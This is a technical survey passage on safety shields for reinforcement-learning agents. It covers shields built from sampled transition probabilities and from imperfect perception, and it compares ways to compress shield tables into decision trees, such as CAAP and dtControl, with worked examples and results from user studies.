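Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action and 95% overall confidence. Their shields met the safety limit in all these tests. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often violated it when there were few samples. But with too few samples, the intervals were so wide that the robust method found no shield for one version of Pacman.

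The intervals alone can't show that a transition is impossible, however many samples there are. The method therefore needs either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for each of them. If the lower limits on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than one minus this minimum, no other transition is possible. On a grid, a minimum is hard to justify because some successors are reached only from a tiny part of a cell.

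This method accounts for uncertainty about the system that produced the samples. If that system is a simulator, the intervals narrow around the simulator's probabilities as the number of samples grows, even if the plant behaves differently. To cover the plant, the user must either sample from the plant itself or widen the intervals by a separate estimate of the simulator's error.

### Unreliable perception

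The margin e is enough only if the measurement is never far off. A neural network that reads camera images can break this condition, because it may misread an image and place an aircraft on the wrong side of the runway. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore estimates how often each true state leads to each possible reading. It assumes that the system's dynamics are known exactly and only the perception is uncertain.

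The method starts from a shield for an agent that always knows its true state. During operation, a program tracks the set of beliefs that fit the readings so far, where a belief assigns a probability to each state. It needs a set because the error rates of the perception are known only as intervals. The program permits an action if, under every belief in the set, the original shield would permit that action with probability at least β. If each action permitted by the original shield keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, a run of H steps is safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is about 36%.

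In one test, an aircraft had to follow the centre line of a runway for 20 steps. The method failed in 25.5% of the runs and blocked every action in another 21.5%. A simpler version, which tracked a single belief, failed in 35.5% and blocked every action in 15.5%. This suggests that shielding can reduce the effect of poor perception but can't eliminate it.

Scarbro and Mangal's theorems apply to finite models. Scarbro and Mangal leave the division of continuous systems into cells, and the resulting error, to other methods. A sampled shield could serve as their original shield, but the actions it wrongly permits would remain allowed. Grid size is another obstacle. The full method was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for one with 82, and Coshy's grid for the ball has 1.43 million cells.

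### Tests on physical machines

Nobody appears to have tested a sampled-grid shield on a physical plant. Brorholt and colleagues evaluate their shields in simulation, usually with the same model they used to build them. Such a test can reveal missed successors but not errors in the model.

The closest hardware test of a grid method is probably Liniger and Lygeros's (2017) *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, which used miniature race cars at ETH Zurich. They computed on a grid the set of states from which a car can stay on the track, with a margin for the difference between a grid point and the other states in its cell, and used this set to plan the car's path. In the experiments, the version with the margin drove more safely, with slightly longer lap times. However, the method plans paths instead of filtering a learning agent's actions, and the margin covers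 errors from the grid but not errors in the model.

Another hardware test shows why a margin for model error is useful. *ORN-CBF* (2025) describes a grid-free safety filter based on a learned function that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In a test on a wheeled robot among obstacles, the function sometimes fell slightly below zero because of measurement noise and differences between the model and the robot. The robot still avoided collisions because the designers had added a small buffer around the obstacles.

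## Compressing the shield into a decision tree

A finished shield is a table with one entry per cell. The ball's shield has 1,430,000 entries, which take about 360 kB even at one bit per action. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, describe embedded devices that have only a few kilobytes of memory. Their table for the cruise-control problem has 300,000 lines and is 418 MB. That is about 1,400 bytes per line, mostly due to the file format, but 300,000 lines would be too many for a person to read in any format.

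Neighbouring cells usually permit the same actions, so a decision tree can store the same shield in less space. Each inner node of the tree compares one variable with a threshold, for example v < 2.06, and each leaf holds a set of permitted actions, which may be empty. To look up a state, the shield starts at the root, goes left if the test is true and right if it is false, and continues until it reaches a leaf. All states that reach the same leaf form a rectangular region. A balanced tree with 3,000 leaves needs about 12 comparisons per lookup.

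### Growing rectangular regions

Brorholt and colleagues shrink Coshy's tables with an algorithm named CAAP, short for Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings. It merges cells into larger rectangular regions without changing the permitted actions of any state. At the start, every cell is a region of its own. The program picks a region, preferring those with low coordinates, and keeps its lower corner fixed. It then tries to move the upper corner outwards by one grid line at a time, each time in a randomly chosen dimension. It keeps a step only if the larger region obeys three rules:

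- All its cells have the same set of permitted actions.
- It doesn't overlap a finished region.
- It doesn't cut any region of the original partition in two. Whatever it leaves of such a region must be a single rectangle or nothing.

If a step breaks either of the first two rules, the program undoes it and stops growing the region in that dimension. When the region can't grow in any dimension, the program moves on to the next one, continuing until the finished regions cover the grid.

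One line of the printed pseudocode measures the enlarged region from the upper corner of the starting region. This is probably a misprint, because the enlarged region would then leave out the starting cells, and the definition in the text uses the lower corner.

The third rule has no effect on a fresh grid, where every step takes in whole cells. It matters when the program runs again on its own output, because a line that bounds one region may pass through the middle of another. Suppose a region one row high grows by one column into the lower row of a block that is two rows high and two columns wide. This leaves an L-shape, which takes two rectangles to cover, so the total number of regions might rise. CAAP then tries to repair this by growing the region further in the same dimension, to the far side of the block, which leaves only the upper row, a single rectangle. If the block is three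 rows high and the region grows into its middle row, the repair fails because strips remain above and below however far the region grows, and the program undoes the step.

### Sixteen cells by hand

Take a shield with two variables, x and y, and two actions, *go* and *brake*. Each entry in this table shows what one cell permits:

| | x from 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
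| y from 3 to 4 | both | both | both | *brake* |
| 2 to 3 | both | both | both | *brake* |
| 1 to 2 | none | both | both | both |
| 0 to 1 | none | both | both | both |

Suppose the program goes through the cells row by row from the bottom left. The first region starts with a cell that allows no actions. It can't grow to the right, where both actions are allowed, but it can grow upwards by one cell, which completes it.

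The next cell, with x from 1 to 2, can grow in either direction. If it grows to the right twice before it grows upwards twice, it reaches x = 4 and can then extend no higher than y = 2, because the cells above on the right permit only *brake*. This region has six cells. The other six cells that permit both actions form a second rectangle at the top left, and the two *brake* cells form the fourth and last region.

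If the cell grows upwards twice first, it reaches y = 3, and the *brake* cells stop it from extending past x = 3. It ends up as a block of eight cells, two wide and four high. The remaining cells that permit both actions lie on either side of this block, and each side needs its own region, so the result has five regions. Both outcomes are equally likely. The second is worse even though its first large region is bigger, so a greedy algorithm like this one may not find the smallest result. Running CAAP several times on the original table and keeping the best result would reduce this risk.

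A list of regions is slow to search, so a second program turns it into a tree. At each node, the program looks for a threshold that cuts through few regions and divides them into two groups of similar size. For the four regions, the tree first tests y < 2. If true, x < 1 separates "none" from "both"; if false, x < 3 separates "both" from *brake*. These three tests replace 16 entries. The five regions need four tests.

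Sometimes a tree can't reproduce the regions exactly. If four rectangles surround a central square like the blades of a pinwheel, every straight line across the whole area cuts through at least one of them, so the tree needs six leaves for five regions. Brorholt and colleagues consider such extra leaves negligible compared with the reduction from CAAP. They also feed the new tree back into CAAP until its size stops falling noticeably, though most of the reduction comes from the first pass.

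### Measured reductions

Brorholt and colleagues report these results for Coshy's shields:

| System | Cells | Regions | Cells per region | Time for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s |

The reduction takes much less time than the synthesis, except for the tiny water tank, where both take 0.1 s. For the ball, half of the decrease in size is trivial, because the shield permits no action in any of the 715,000 cells in the location Stop, and a single test can separate these cells from the rest.

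The memory saving is smaller than the table suggests, because a test takes more space than a table entry. With six bytes per test (two for the variable and threshold, and two for each branch), a tree with 2,972 leaves takes about 18 kB. That is a twentieth of the original 360 kB, but still too much for a device with a few kilobytes of memory.

The tree permits exactly the same actions as the table, so testing one also tests the other. The agent that kept the ball bouncing in all 10,000 test runs used the compressed shield in both training and testing.

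The shape of the border between action sets largely determines how many regions remain. A straight border along a grid line needs few regions, while a sloping or curved one turns into a staircase with a region for every few steps. New coordinates that straighten the borders therefore make the tree smaller as well as the grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* reports the sizes of trees after a similar reduction:

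| System | Cells, original coordinates | Tree nodes | Cells, new coordinates | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 520,000 | 940 | 650 | 49 |
| Satellite | 176,400 | 4,913 | 27,300 | 544 |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 99 | 400 | 32 |

Some of these node counts are even, but a binary tree has one more leaf than it has tests, so its total number of nodes is odd. The counts probably include only leaves or only tests.

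The 940 nodes for the ball are far fewer than the 2,972 regions from Coshy, although Coshy's grid isn't much finer once the Stop cells are left out. Random bounces may contribute to the difference. Coshy simulated each starting point only once, so two neighbouring cells near the border can get different permissions because the simulated bounces happened to be weaker in one, and each such irregularity adds regions.

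### Dropping actions is safe, adding them isn't

A tree can be smaller still if it doesn't have to match the table exactly, but only some deviations are safe. Let σ(C) be the set of actions that the shield permits in cell C, and σ′(C) the set that the tree permits. The tree preserves the shield's guarantee if

∅ ≠ σ′(C) ⊆ σ(C) for every safe cell C.

The proof is the same as for the full shield. Every action that the tree permits in a safe cell leads only to safe cells, where the tree again permits at least one action.

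Permitting even one more action in a cell can break the safety guarantee, because the shield already permits every action that is safe in the game. Removing every action from a safe cell is also dangerous if the system can still reach it, because the agent would have no permitted action there.

An ordinary learned tree doesn't account for this asymmetry. Machine learning usually allows a few errors on the training data to get better predictions on new data. A tree with 99.9% accuracy on the ball's 715,000 cells outside Stop would misclassify 715 of them. Most of these errors would probably lie along the borders between action sets, where an extra action is most likely to be dangerous.

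If the shield comes from samples, a tree that follows the rule can still increase the risk. In the game with four speed bands, the sampled shield permits both actions in A and B, and wrongly permits *brake* in C. A tree with the single test "slower than C" could keep only *go* in A and B, and *brake* in C. This tree adds no actions, but it forces every agent to enter C repeatedly, whereas a cautious agent could have stayed in A under the original table. A tree that always brakes would be even smaller, and it is actually safe from A or B. The rule allows both trees because they are equally safe in the sampled game.

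### Trees from other tools

The best-known tool for such trees is dtControl. In *dtControl*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) require the tree to fit the table exactly, except where the user allows the tool to drop actions. Brorholt and colleagues nevertheless describe earlier tree methods, including dtControl, as approximate.

CAAP merges small regions into larger ones, whereas dtControl starts with the whole table and splits it. For each possible test, it calculates how mixed the two resulting parts would be. The measure is the entropy,

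−Σ pᵤ log pᵤ,

where pᵤ is the share of entries with label u, and each different set of actions counts as a label. The tool chooses the test with the lowest total and repeats the process in each part until all entries in a part agree.

This method is also greedy. In the 4 × 4 example, x < 2 and y < 2 have the same entropy, since each splits the grid into halves of six "both" cells and two others. A tree that starts with y < 2 needs three tests in total, but one that starts with x < 2 needs five. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so an efficient method that always finds it is unlikely to exist.

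To get smaller trees, dtControl can stop splitting as soon as all remaining states have at least one permitted action in common, and then keep only an action they share. This obeys the rule for safe deviations. The 2020 study measured the effect in leaves, using tests on single variables:

| System | Table entries | Leaves with all permitted actions | Leaves with one action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
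| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Voltage converter | 593,089 | 136 | 5 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 115 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |

The heating tree tests the temperatures of only two rooms, so the building needs two sensors instead of ten. Such trees make poor shields, though, because a learning agent needs a choice of actions. The cruise-control tree with two leaves only lets the car slow down until it reaches its minimum speed, so the car never crashes into the one in front but doesn't follow it closely either. In the 2021 paper, Ashok and colleagues show that 11 nodes are enough to keep every permitted action if an expert supplies tests based on the equations of motion. A black-box simulator doesn't provide the knowledge needed to write such tests.

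*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff et al., 2025) extends dtControl by merging identical parts of the tree, so that several branches can lead to the same node. The resulting diagrams are on average 16% smaller than the trees. The number of tests falls from 8,648 to 344 for the ten heated rooms, without any loss of permitted actions, but only from 493 to 476 for cruise control.

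Some of these savings come from states that the table doesn't contain. The last step of Chakraborty and colleagues' method may change the diagram's output for such states in any way that makes the diagram smaller. dtControl's tables list only states with at least one permitted action, so they leave out the unsafe cells. In the 4 × 4 example, leaving out the two cells that permit no action could save the test x < 1, but the tree would then permit both actions in those cells. This does no harm if all arrows are exact, because the system never enters those cells. But sampling may have missed a successor in one of them, and if the system reached it, the tree would let the agent continue instead of triggering the fallback. It is therefore safer to keep the unsafe cells in the table and label them "none", as CAAP does.

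States outside the grid raise a similar problem, because a tree returns an answer for every state. Unless the tree also tests the grid's outer limits, it returns the same answer for a ball rising at 20 m/s as for one rising at 12.99 m/s.

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, search for the best policy that a tree of limited depth can represent in a finite model with known probabilities, instead of starting from a fixed table of actions. For a model with 1.5 million states, they cut a dtControl tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. Such a loss is acceptable in speed or cost, but not in a shield's safety. The method is therefore better suited to the agent's policy than to the shield. Its trees may output an unavailable action, in which case the program picks an available one at random. A shield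 could supply the list of available actions.

Schilling, one of the shield's developers, also worked on a search that needs only a black-box simulator. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, go through all trees up to a given size, run each from chosen initial states, and keep the one that performs best. With P possible tests, n nodes and A actions, a fixed tree shape gives up to

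Pⁿ · Aⁿ⁺¹

trees. For 40 tests and two actions, this is about a million with three nodes and 42 trillion with seven.

Their program skips trees that would behave exactly like one it has already tried. Suppose the test is x ≥ 1 and the smallest x that passed it during the run was 2.3. Every decision would have been the same with x ≥ 2, so the program goes straight to x ≥ 3. For the cart-pole, this reduced the number of trees run from 2.2 million to 49,000. The result is the best tree for the given thresholds, but only for the chosen initial states, for runs of limited length and for a deterministic system. Each leaf also holds a single action. The method therefore produces a small controller that could run under a shield but can't replace it.

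### What a reader can find in a tree

A readable tree can expose a mistake in the model. Ashok and colleagues noticed that their small cruise-control tree made the car slow down even when the car in front was far away. This led them to discover that the model didn't describe the behaviour they had intended.

Missed successors are much harder to see, because the tree contains actions but not the arrows between cells. In the game with speed bands, the faulty shield permits fewer actions as the speed rises, which looks sensible. A reader would recognise the mistake only by knowing that the brakes are too weak for the fastest 0.2% of C, which the tree doesn't show.

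Isolated misses may be detectable in the compressed shield. If the simulations found a dangerous successor from every cell in an area except one, that cell permits an action that all its neighbours forbid, and CAAP has to give it a region of its own. A program could list the smallest regions and run more simulations there. Permitting the action in such a cell may also be correct, since the grid lines cut each cell's image differently. But a user who doesn't want to check can remove the extra action, provided that another one remains. The rule for safe deviations allows this, and it restricts the agent very little.

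This check finds nothing if the same successor is missing from a whole row of cells, because the border then shifts by a cell or more along its entire length and looks as regular as before. Only more sample points or a sound method can reveal such an error.

With two variables, a plot is easier to read than a tree with thousands of leaves, and Brorholt and colleagues found plots of their shields helpful during development. Shields with three or more variables are hard to draw, so a tree is more useful for them, but only if it is small. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a policy tree limited to 32 leaves as possibly too large to interpret exactly, though a reader can still understand its parts. The ball's shield has almost a hundred times that many regions.

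### Studies with people

Several experiments suggest that people can follow small trees. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants worked faster with a tree than with a neural network and rated the tree more usable. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people predicted an agent's decisions more accurately with trees. However, participants with little computer science experience did better with a modified text description.

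Judging whether a tree's answer is safe is a different task from following the tree to that answer. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something closer to judging safety. Its 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag and a set of formal rules for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Presenting the rules as a decision tree instead of a formula or English text made no significant difference.

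Participants tended to err by approving the rules, which is the more dangerous mistake. When the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. These rules described whole plans rather than single actions, so the figures don't apply directly to shields. But an inspector looking for a wrongly permitted action faces a similar problem, since one bad case among many good ones makes the shield unsafe.

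Recent work hasn't closed this gap. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures readability by proxies, such as the number of leaves, and calls for user studies. *ReShap* (2026) includes a study in which 50 people work out which action a tree chooses in Ms. Pac-Man, which again tests whether they can follow the tree. A direct test for shields that would be easy to set up is to add a forbidden action to a few leaves of a correct tree and count how many of the altered leaves engineers find.
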